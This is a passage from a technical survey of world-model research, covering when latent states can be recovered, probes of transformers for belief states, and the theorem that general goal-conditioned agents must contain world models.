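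An encoder trained only to predict the action between consecutive observations can discard too much. If a robot in a long corridor can step left, step right or stay, the encoder could keep only the remainder of the robot's position divided by three. The change in that remainder reveals every action, but the encoder can't distinguish positions 3, 6 and 9. This encoder fails when it must predict the first action from observations two steps apart. A robot that goes from position 4 to 6 in two steps must have stepped right first, while one that goes from 4 to 3 cannot have, yet the remainder is 0 at both 6 and 3.

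Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, calculate when inferring an action with an inverse model is easier than predicting the whole next state with a forward model. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, suppose the state has 100 numbers, the action has two, and four of the state's numbers are enough to infer the action. If both kinds of noise affect the next state equally, the forward model causes at least about 640 times as much average error in the next state as the inverse model does.

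An inverse model can leave out information an agent needs. For example, a driver can't control the weather, so the model need not encode it, even though the weather affects how the driver should drive.

### Why continuous states are harder

Positions, speeds and angles vary continuously, so the learner can't find them by sorting observations into a few clusters. If z is the list of hidden variables, the image they produce is x = g(z). *Independent component analysis* tries to recover z from x by assuming that the hidden variables are independent. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that this assumption is not enough to recover z when g can be any nonlinear function.

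A rotation of a Gaussian shows why. If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables, plotting them against each other gives a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are also independent standard Gaussians. Both pairs have the same distribution, so we can't tell from the cloud which pair is the original.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives a worse, nonlinear version, which turns each point by an angle proportional to its distance from the centre. Points at distance 0.5 turn by 90 degrees and points at distance 1 by 180 degrees. Each circle around the centre maps to itself, so the cloud keeps its distribution, but straight lines through the centre become spirals. The same method works for other independent continuous variables if we first transform each one to be Gaussian, then apply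 the spiral and undo the transformation. This gives new independent variables with the original distributions, each of which mixes the true ones.

### What changing conditions, actions and sparsity add

Further structure can rule out such mixtures. Suppose wind sometimes widens the spread of z₁ but not of z₂. On calm days the cloud of points is round and any rotation fits, but on windy days it is an ellipse. Rotating the ellipse by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees makes the variables correlated, so only the original axes give independent variables in both conditions.

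Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Latent State Transitions in Non-Linear Dynamical Systems*, use this idea to recover the transition function as well as the states. In their model, the next state is z(t) = f(z(t−1), s(t)), where s is an outside disturbance, such as wind on a cart that balances a pole. They make four main assumptions:

- The observation determines the state.
- Each hidden variable has its own disturbance, independent of the others within any one condition.
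- From a given state, different disturbances lead to different next states.
- The conditions differ enough to change the distributions of both the disturbances and the states. For K hidden variables, this takes at least 2K conditions.

A model that matches the distribution of the observations then has the right hidden variables, up to their order and an invertible, possibly nonlinear function of each one separately. It also has the right transition function in those coordinates. A constant wind would violate the last assumption.

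In a simulated cart-pole with five training levels of gravity, the recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. The theorem does not guarantee this, since it requires eight conditions for four state variables. On synthetic data that met the assumptions, the correlation was 0.94 for the states but only 0.64 for the disturbances. The lower correlation for the disturbances matters because the proof uses them to recover f. The learned transitions still predicted well, with a squared error of 0.20 eight steps ahead, compared with 0.59 for a method with linear transitions.

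Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Identifiable Representation and Model Learning for Latent Dynamic Systems*, do without noise altogether and rely on actions. The hidden state follows z(t+1) = A·z(t) + B·u(t), where the experimenter chooses the input u freely. Let τ be the function that turns the true state into the learned one. A learned model with matrices Â and B̂ that predicts perfectly must satisfy

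τ(A·z + B·u) = Â·τ(z) + B̂·u

for every z and u. Changing u alone changes the right side in proportion to u, so τ must be linear along the direction in which the input pushes. Over the following steps the system carries each push into other directions, until τ has to be linear in all of them. A spiral is therefore impossible.

Sparsity removes most of the remaining ambiguity. Zhang and Xie write the system as a chain in which the input enters only the last variable, and each other variable takes the previous value of the variable after it. With one input and a known number of variables, the learner then recovers A exactly and the hidden variables up to a common scale.

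Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, aim to separate groups of variables. Their method, IFactor, sorts them by whether the action directly affects them and whether they affect present or future reward. In a car, for example:

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Speed, position, direction | Music, air conditioning |
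| Not controllable | Other vehicles, weather | Distant scenery |

Liu, Huang and colleagues prove that a learner can recover each group up to a one-to-one function, which separates the groups from one another but may leave the variables within a group mixed. The proof assumes that the function from the hidden variables and the other influences on the reward to the observation and the future reward is invertible. It also assumes that this function's sensitivities vary enough from state to state, which rules out linear functions. They conclude that a policy needs both groups in the left column, whereas an earlier method, Denoised MDP, kept only the controllable one.

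Zhang and Xie point out that a one-step independence test would classify an object's position as uncontrollable, because a force changes the object's velocity at the next step but its position only at the step after. IFactor's definition has the same weakness, since it counts a variable as controllable only if the last action affects it directly.

### Joint-embedding models recover Gaussian worlds

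A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, learns from pairs of related observations, such as nearby video frames, without reconstructing pixels. It trains an encoder so that one frame's *embedding*, the list of numbers the encoder produces, predicts the other's. The encoder could make this prediction trivial by giving every image the same embedding. A variant called LeJEPA prevents that by pushing the embeddings towards a standard Gaussian distribution.

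Klindt and colleagues asked when LeJEPA recovers the hidden variables. They consider worlds in which the N variables evolve independently, their distribution doesn't change over time, and each next value is a function of the last one plus independent noise. In the Gaussian case,

z′ = ρ·z + √(1 − ρ²)·η

where η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two frames. Let h(z) be the embedding of the image that z produces. LeJEPA minimises the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² while keeping h(z) standard Gaussian. The theorem states that this average is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and reaches that value only if h(z) = Q·z, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

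The proof splits each coordinate of h into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between the two frames, a part of degree d has correlation ρ^d. With ρ = 0.9, a linear feature has correlation 0.9 and a purely quadratic one 0.81. A feature with variance one and correlation c adds 2(1 − c) to the loss, which is 0.2 for the linear feature and 0.38 for the quadratic one. Any nonlinearity therefore makes the features of nearby frames less alike and raises the loss. The spiral map preserves the Gaussian distribution, but it is nonlinear, so its loss is higher than that of a linear map that also preserves it.

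The second theorem proves that the Gaussian is the only distribution in this class of worlds for which every best embedding is linear. The best embedding consists of the features that change most slowly. For a variable with density p that drifts under constant noise, these features φ satisfy

φ″ + (log p)′·φ′ = −λ·φ

If φ is linear, φ″ is zero and φ′ is constant, so (log p)′ must be linear in z. This makes log p quadratic and p Gaussian. For a variable spread evenly between two walls, (log p)′ is zero and the slowest feature is half a cosine wave. This feature keeps positions in the right order but distorts the distances between them. Moving a tenth of the way across the room changes it about six times as much in the middle as next to a wall.

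A rotation doesn't matter for many planning problems. Klindt and colleagues prove that if rotation doesn't change the cost, as with the distance to a goal, planning with the embeddings gives the same actions as planning with the true variables. They also bound the error from imperfect training. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the embedding has the right variances and covariances, the mean squared error of h(z) is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.06.

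In simulations, Klindt and colleagues scrambled Gaussian variables with a nonlinear function and measured R², the share of the variables' variance that a linear readout recovers. R² was between 0.73 and 0.78 for the raw observations, while for LeJEPA's embeddings it stayed above 0.999 at every size tested from 2 to 2,048 variables. With 4,096 variables, the R² for the embeddings fell to 0.66, but using four times as many examples per training step brought it back to 0.999.

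The Reacher test used images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles came from the Gaussian process above, R² reached 0.95. Klindt and colleagues then trained the same encoder on 10,000 episodes of an arm that followed a learned, goal-directed policy. The true angles now explained at most half the variance of the embedding, whatever the gap between frames. With frames one step apart, a linear readout of the embedding recovered 71 percent of the variance of the first joint and none of the second. With frames eight steps apart, it recovered about 80 percent of both, so the embedding still held much of the information in distorted form. Goal-directed trajectories break several assumptions, because the angles are not Gaussian, the joints move at different speeds, and the angles wrap around. The experiment does not separate their effects.

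### Recovering what the actions do

The theorems of Klindt and colleagues cover the state but not actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, July 2026) adds actions. In its setting, the hidden state is Gaussian, follows z′ = A·z + B·a + noise, and can be determined from the image. The learner trains an encoder h, whose embeddings are Gaussian, and a predictor F, which predicts the next embedding from the current one and the action. The policy that collected the data may choose actions based on the state. Two margins, which both depend on that policy, determine what the learner can recover.

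The *representation margin* is the smallest eigenvalue of R minus the square of the largest, where R is the covariance matrix of A·z + B·a, the predictable part of the next state. Suppose the state and action predict 90 percent of the variance of one hidden variable and 70 percent of another. The square of the first variable is then 81 percent predictable, so it is more predictable than the second variable, and the margin is 0.7 − 0.81 = −0.11. An encoder might gain by using its second coordinate for a nonlinear function of the first variable. If the percentages are 80 and 70, the margin is 0.7 − 0.64 = 0.06, and the true variables are the most predictable features.

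The *transition margin* is the smallest variance, in any direction, that the action still has once the state is known. Suppose that z′ = 0.5z + 0.4a plus noise, and that the recorded agent always chose a = z. Every record then also fits z′ = 0.9z, a model in which actions have no effect. At z = 1, both models predict 0.9 for the action 1, but for the action −1 the true model predicts 0.1 and the wrong one still predicts 0.9. The transition margin is zero here, although the representation margin is positive and the learner can recover the state.

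If both margins are positive, every best solution recovers the state up to one rotation or reflection, and F gives the correct average result of every action in every state. If the transition margin is small, imperfect training can still leave large errors on actions that vary more than the recorded ones. When the agent's actions vary around its usual choice with standard deviation σ, a predictor can have an error of δ on the recorded behaviour and δ/σ² on more varied actions. With σ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 on the recorded behaviour can become 1 on more varied actions, which is as large as the variance of a hidden variable.

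Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested this on four nonlinear observation functions, with five runs each. When σ was zero, the models predicted the effects of the recorded actions accurately but those of other actions badly, although they had recovered the state. A planner that used such a model chose action sequences that ended far from where the model predicted. These errors nearly vanished as σ grew. In a separate test, the error did not change suddenly when the representation margin passed through zero, so a positive margin is sufficient but apparently not necessary. The theory covers only linear Gaussian dynamics and unlimited data, and Zhang, Guan and colleagues leave partially observed states to future work.

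### Behaviour that varies enough

Each of these results needs data from behaviour that varies in a particular way. HOMER requires the agent to reach every state, Hızlı and colleagues require the conditions to change, and Zhang and Xie require the experimenter to try different inputs from the same state. A skilled policy tends to visit few states and take the same action each time it returns to one, so even a large set of its records can be a poor source for a world model. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk with equal spread in all directions.

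The variation also has to be independent of anything the model leaves out. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, note that learned transition probabilities describe the effects of acting if the actions were random, or if nothing outside the modelled state influenced both the action and its result. Suppose drivers brake when they see ice that the camera does not show. A model trained on their records will associate braking with skidding. The image no longer determines everything that matters, so part of the state is truly hidden again, and more data from the same drivers do not help.

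HOMER collects varied data by building policies for reaching every state. The theorems for continuous states assume such data. Liu, Feng and colleagues offer a practical method for collecting it, without a comparable guarantee. A generator trained on videos proposes plausible next states, an inverse model infers an action that would lead to each, and the world model predicts where each action would lead. The agent then takes the action for which the proposal and the prediction disagree most, and learns from the result. On nine simulated grid-world and robot tasks, this made learning twice as sample-efficient as existing methods and improved the policies trained with the model by more than 22 percent.

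## What trained networks recover from partial observations (2018 to 2026)

Many current world models are neural networks trained to predict, and no theorem establishes what such a network will recover. *When do neural networks learn world models?* proves recovery, but only for models that favour low-degree functions and learn from many tasks at once. Researchers have therefore trained networks on data from fully known environments and examined what the networks learned.

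### A model trained to predict

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes models that predict observations directly from models that compress the history into a *latent state*, a list of numbers, and predict how it changes. Ha and Schmidhuber drew wide attention to latent models in 2018. The best-known example today is Dreamer, which Hafner and colleagues have developed through several versions. For each step of its recorded experience, Dreamer does the following:

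1. It predicts a probability distribution for the next latent state from the previous latent state and action.
2. It corrects that distribution using the new observation.
3. It reconstructs the observation and predicts the reward from the corrected state.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the errors in step 3 and the gap between the distributions in steps 1 and 2.

Steps 1 and 2 correspond to the two halves of the belief update in the first section. The agent then practises on sequences that the model generates with step 1 alone, so it needs less real experience.

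This objective rewards prediction but does not determine what the latent state means. Re-encoding every latent state with a reversible function, and adjusting the rest of the network to match, changes neither the reconstructions nor the gap between the two distributions, so the training loss stays the same. This is the same freedom as the similarity transform, except that the function may be nonlinear.

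### Belief states in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states inside a *transformer*, the type of network behind language models. They trained a small transformer to predict the next letter in sequences from Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step, Mess3 stays in its current state with probability 0.9. Each state emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

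An observer who knows these rules and sees an A gives the three states probabilities 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. After a second A, the probabilities become 0.975, 0.013 and 0.013. If the second letter is a B instead, they become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. The observer's beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle.

Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers (*activations*) in the network's last layer for every input sequence. They then fitted a linear regression, called a *probe*, to compute the three belief probabilities from these numbers. The probe's output reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the probe on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the probe put every point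 near the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief. This is not true of a second process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the observer has to remember the first to predict the third. Shai and colleagues also found the beliefs in a network trained on this process, though only by combining the activations of all layers. Distances between the beliefs in the network matched distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² of 0.31).

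The result doesn't show that the network contains an explicit model. In the Tiger problem, the prediction q is 0.15 + 0.7b, so a linear probe could read the belief b from a network that stored only q. The same holds whenever any two different mixtures of hidden states give different probabilities for future observations.

### Reading a belief and using it

A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes as it should. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this in November 2026 with the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They changed the activations just enough for the probe to read a chosen belief, and compared the network's next-letter probabilities with those the belief implies. They compared three ways of finding the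 directions to change:

| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search for directions that steer correctly | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The probe that predicted the belief most accurately was by far the worst at steering. Ordinary regression weights each independent direction by its covariance with the belief divided by its variance, so a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get a very large weight from a tiny covariance. A tiny change in the activations can then change the probe's prediction while barely affecting the network's output. The ridge penalty prevents this by adding a constant to the divisor.

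Interventions along the right directions make the Mess3 network respond as if its belief had changed. However, Emneby and colleagues intervened just before the output, where changing the belief is equivalent to changing the next-letter probabilities. The experiment shows that the output depends on a belief-like quantity, but not whether the earlier layers compute it by anything like Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes how the layers build up this quantity and reports that recurrent networks have the same geometry. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) offers a stricter benchmark, which requires that states proposed for a network predict transitions in new data and that interventions on them have the expected effect. It uses an untrained transformer as a control.

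### A street map learned from taxi routes

A researcher can test whether a network's predictions are consistent with a single world without looking inside the network. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, based on records of taxi rides. Each sequence contained a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". The hidden state is the current intersection, one of 4,580, which the network must infer from the turns.

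The networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100 percent of their predicted turns were legal, and a probe identified the current intersection from their activations at least 91 percent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues point out that predicting legal moves can be too easy. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 spaces high, where play continues until the board is full, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. It knows nothing about the board. They built a better measure on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, by which two pasts lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same futures. This is also how Moore defined equivalent states. The measure has two parts:

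- *Compression* checks pairs of routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The network should allow the same continuations after both.
- *Distinction* checks pairs that lead to different states. The network should allow the continuations that are legal from one state and not from the other.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
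|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two networks have low recall partly because of how the measure is defined. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would reject legal but roundabout ones, and the measure counts that as an error. This doesn't explain the poor compression scores, because the shortest way onward does not depend on how the driver arrived.

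Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they corrupted correct routes at the same error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors alone do not explain the network's map.

The incoherence mattered once a trip went off the expected route. Replacing one turn in a hundred with a random legal turn reduced the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network from 99 to 69 percent, and replacing one in ten reduced it to 8 percent. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time when half of its turns were random. It had the most training data, but quantity alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the network in the second row had ten times as many routes as the first and did no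 better. The board game Othello gave a similar result. A network trained on random synthetic games scored well on both measures, and one trained on championship games scored badly.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions has learned the law that governs their motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it the planets' positions but not the masses or velocities. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

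An *inductive bias probe* tests how a network handles a new task. It trains a copy of the network a little further on a small data set whose answers depend only on the hidden state, then checks the copy's answers on new cases. If the network organises its inputs by state, it should give similar answers for similar states. The orbit network often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for similar ones.

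In a more direct test, Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave the network some true values of the gravitational force, trained it to predict the rest, and then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, one of which made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a simple method that was given the true state.

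The evidence from Othello is more mixed. A transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 on the half of the probe that checks whether a network treats equal boards alike, and one without that training scored 0.71. When both were trained to predict which side had more tiles, the first was right 96 percent of the time and the second 75 percent, so the first had clearly learned something about the board from predicting moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues found that it tended to group together boards with the same legal moves, a coarser grouping than the full state gives.

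Two papers from 2026 changed the interpretation of the orbit result. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to the way the original network received its data. Each coordinate was split into 7,000 bins, and each bin started with an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Even after 20 billion symbols of training, a linear readout of position from these codes had an R² of only 0.86. A network needs accurate positions to compute distances, and the force depends on distance.

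Liu, Sanborn and colleagues made three changes. They gave the network continuous coordinates, added noise to its inputs during training so that small errors did not build up, and limited how far back it could look. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued it. With only the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces. Their test orbits were simpler, though, with one planet and the same gravitational pull in every system, so the network did not have to infer hidden masses.

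*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that training a network further to test it can corrupt the physics it had learned. If so, the test itself could produce a nonsensical force law. The original finding still matters to anyone who plans to adapt a network to new tasks by training it further, because the test also trained the network further. But the finding is no longer good evidence that transformers in general cannot learn such laws from sequences.

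### Pinductor: a language model that writes POMDPs

Instead of searching a trained network for a hidden model, a learner can have a language model write one as a program. In May 2026, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, introduced Pinductor, which does this without ever seeing the hidden states. The language model receives a description of the task, the names and types of the variables that make up a state, and usually ten recorded episodes of actions, observations and rewards. Pinductor then proceeds as follows:

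1. The language model writes four functions, for the starting state, the transitions, the observations and the rewards.
2. Pinductor draws a small set of possible starting states, typically ten, and moves each one forward with the recorded actions. This set approximates a belief state.
3. At each step, it compares the observation that each state predicts with the recorded one. A state whose prediction is at distance d gets weight exp(−d/0.2) in the grid tasks.
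4. The program's score is the average logarithm of these weights under the belief, added up over each episode.
5. The language model receives the program, its score, its worst errors and the situations in which candidate programs disagree, and writes improved versions.
6. A planner acts on the belief that the chosen program produces. Pinductor refines the program again after each new episode.

The weights in step 3 are needed because the programs are mostly deterministic. Without them, a program that got one square of an image wrong would give the recorded data probability zero, and the language model would get no feedback on how close the program was.

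Most of the tests were grid worlds in which the agent sees a patch of 3 × 3 squares. In Lava it must find a gap in a wall of lava, in Unlock it must fetch a key, and in Four rooms it must find a goal in a 19 × 19 grid. In Block, a gripper sorts six blocks but sees only the stack in front of it. The main comparison was with POMDP Coder, a similar method that sees the hidden states during learning. The table gives average rewards:

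| Method | Lava | Unlock | Four rooms | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible, with the state visible | 0.727 | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.383 |
| True model, Pinductor's filter and planner | 0.564 | 0.748 | 0.379 | 0.256 |
| POMDP Coder | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.280 | 0.352 |
| Pinductor | 0.594 | 0.357 | 0.433 | 0.163 |
| DreamerV3, given the same recorded episodes | 0.257 | 0.623 | 0.480 | 0.165 |
| Counting transitions, with states visible | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.071 | 0.000 |

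Pinductor played three episodes of its own, while DreamerV3 played 1,000. The differences between Pinductor and POMDP Coder on the grid worlds are too small to distinguish from noise with ten runs per task.

Some of this success comes from the language model's prior knowledge. The grid worlds are part of a public benchmark, MiniGrid, whose name appeared in the language model's output in 48 of 50 runs even after Six and colleagues had replaced the meaningful labels. Without a task description, Pinductor's reward on Lava fell to zero. The data also matter, since refinement and new episodes raised the success rate on Lava from 8 to 83 percent.

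Because each model is a program, Six and colleagues could compare it with the true environment in every state. On Block, the programs that Pinductor used were wrong only about what happens when the gripper tries to move past the end of the row. The gripper stays put in the true environment, but the wrong programs make it reappear at the other end. The recorded episodes never included such a move, so both versions fitted them equally well. Episodes with an exact program earned 0.257 on average, while those with a wrong one earned nothing because the planner kept trying to use this nonexistent shortcut.

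On Lava, a wrong model did little harm. Half the runs ended with a program in which lava blocks the agent, when entering it actually ends the episode. These runs scored 0.457, compared with 0.514 for runs that ended with an exact program. Under either rule the agent gains nothing by stepping into lava, so the best action is the same everywhere.

In four rooms, apparently exact recovery was not enough for good performance. Of 49 programs that the language model wrote in a single attempt, 40 counted as exact in a comparison of transitions, rewards and observations, yet these earned only 0.049 against an optimum of 0.639. Six and colleagues blame the belief filter and the planner, and even the true model earned only 0.379 with them. But they can't account for the whole gap, because Pinductor's refined programs earned 0.433 with the same filter and planner. The starting belief may explain the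 rest. The comparison left out the function that draws the starting state, so a program could count as exact while placing the doorways in the wrong squares, and its belief would then be wrong from the first step.

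## Whether a general agent must contain a world model (2024 to 2026)

A network trained to predict does not necessarily recover its environment, as the taxi-route networks showed. Other researchers ask whether an agent that succeeds at enough different tasks must know how its environment works, whatever its design and training.

### The good regulator theorem

The claim has a well-known precursor in cybernetics. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, which are devices that keep some outcome steady while a system varies. They concluded that any regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system, meaning that the two have the same structure.

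Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that Conant and Ashby's proof establishes much less. Under its assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system with one fixed action. Conant and Ashby count this assignment of actions to states as the model, even if it assigns the same action to every state. For example, if a cellar stays at 12 degrees whenever its door is shut, whatever the weather, then a device that always keeps the door shut regulates the temperature perfectly. The device counts as a model of the weather, but it has no information about it.

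John Wentworth proposed a fix in 2021. His regulator observes the system, stores a summary of its observations, and only then learns which of many tasks it has to perform. If the tasks vary enough, the summary must preserve everything the observations reveal about the system's state. Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle, which Wikipedia traces to Francis and Wonham in 1976. For example, a cruise control that holds its speed exactly on any steady slope has to keep a running total of its past errors, and that total acts as a model of a constant push.

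### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which, so it predicts what happens when somebody changes one of them.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden variable determines which treatment works, and an experimenter sets it to 1 with a probability α that the agent knows. Suppose treatment A can cure only when the variable is 1, and treatment B only when it is 0. As α rises, a good agent switches from B to A when both cure equally often. If it switches at α = 0.4, it behaves as if 0.4 times A's cure rate when the variable is 1 equals 0.6 times B's cure rate when the variable is 0. This makes A's rate 1.5 times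 B's.

The proof repeats this step for many interventions, including some that hide part of the agent's view. If the agent always responds optimally, its choices determine exactly which variables influence its score and with what probabilities. If it falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems of this kind. It assumes that the observer knows how the agent is scored and that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables that determine the score. The agent never has to plan several steps ahead.

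### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals, including goals that take many steps. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes its current state. Every state can be reached from every other, the transition probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent has at least two actions.

The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Several such goals can form a sequence, which the agent must complete in order, and sequences can be joined by "or". For instance, a maintenance robot could be told to either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

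The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that maps a goal and a history to an action. It has *failure rate* δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 succeeds at least 40 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or was trained. They prove that its policy determines every transition probability of the environment, with an error that shrinks as the depth grows or the failure rate falls.

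### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose an observer wants to know p, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The observer gives the agent a goal that involves N trials. In each trial the agent goes to s, takes action a and sees whether it lands in s′. The agent can satisfy the goal in either of two ways:

- *Few*: take action a at the start, then complete N trials in which s′ occurs at most k times.
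- *Many*: take a different action, b, at the start, then complete N trials in which s′ occurs more than k times.

The agent's first action commits it to one of these, so the observer needs to see only that action. Returning to s for each trial does not affect the chance of success, because the agent has unlimited time and some policy always gets there eventually. The chance therefore depends only on p, N and k. With p = 0.3 and ten trials, the chances are:

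| k | Few (at most k) | Many (more than k) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Many |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Many |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Few |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Few |

An optimal agent switches from "many" to "few" at k = 3. The observer can estimate p by dividing k by the number of trials, which gives 0.3. The published algorithm subtracts one half from k before dividing, which gives 0.25. An optimal agent would switch at 3 for any p between about 0.26 and 0.355, so ten trials cannot determine p more precisely. With 100 trials, the agent switches at 30, and the range narrows to between 0.296 and 0.306.

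An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse option if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 2 it may choose "few", because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62. At k = 3 it may choose "many", because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. At k = 1 and k = 4 the worse option is less than half as likely to succeed, so the agent must choose the better one. The agent therefore switches from "many" to "few" at k = 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate is between 0.2 and 0.4.

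### The error bound

The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let X be the number of trials in which s′ occurs, and let k* be the switching point. The agent's choices just below and at k* imply that

Pr(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and Pr(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

For an optimal agent both right-hand sides are one half, so k* is the median of X. For other agents, k* can be further from the centre, and a standard inequality limits how far. The chance that X is at least t standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. If k* is t standard deviations from the mean, then (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) can be at most 1/(1 + t²), which gives t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The mean is Np and the standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)), so dividing by N gives

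|k*/N − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) )

Each trial takes two sub-goals and the initial action takes one, so N trials need a depth of n = 2N + 1. In terms of n, the bound is √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.5 and a depth of 101, the bound is 0.071 for an agent with no failures and 0.1 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. Deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.99 also has a bound of 0.071 if it maintains that rate up to a depth of 10,001.

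Rare events are an exception. If p is 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 is 0.0045 even for an optimal agent, so an estimate of zero would satisfy it. An agent can therefore be competent at goals of moderate length without knowing that some unlikely transitions exist.

The agent also does not need to be good at every goal, since the proof uses only about N either-or goals for each transition. It can succeed without a full causal model. For example, the transition probabilities might determine how often a lamp and a heater come on together without determining which one switches on the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

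### Short-sighted agents

If every goal must be met at the next step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It makes the same choice whether two actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal for all such goals does not constrain any single transition probability. Their proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are.

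### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The tests used a simpler either-or goal, which required a certain number of successes in a row or a certain number of failures in a row.

With goals of depth 10, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the agents with the least data to 0.066 for those with the most. With depth 50, it fell from 0.157 to 0.034. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error for the agents with the most data only to 0.031, presumably because the agents were slightly wrong about the environment. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovery still worked when the average failure rate was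 low.

The agents in this experiment were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its data and planned with them, and the recovery algorithm was given only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model that an agent already has, but provides no evidence about agents built without one.

### When competence is uneven

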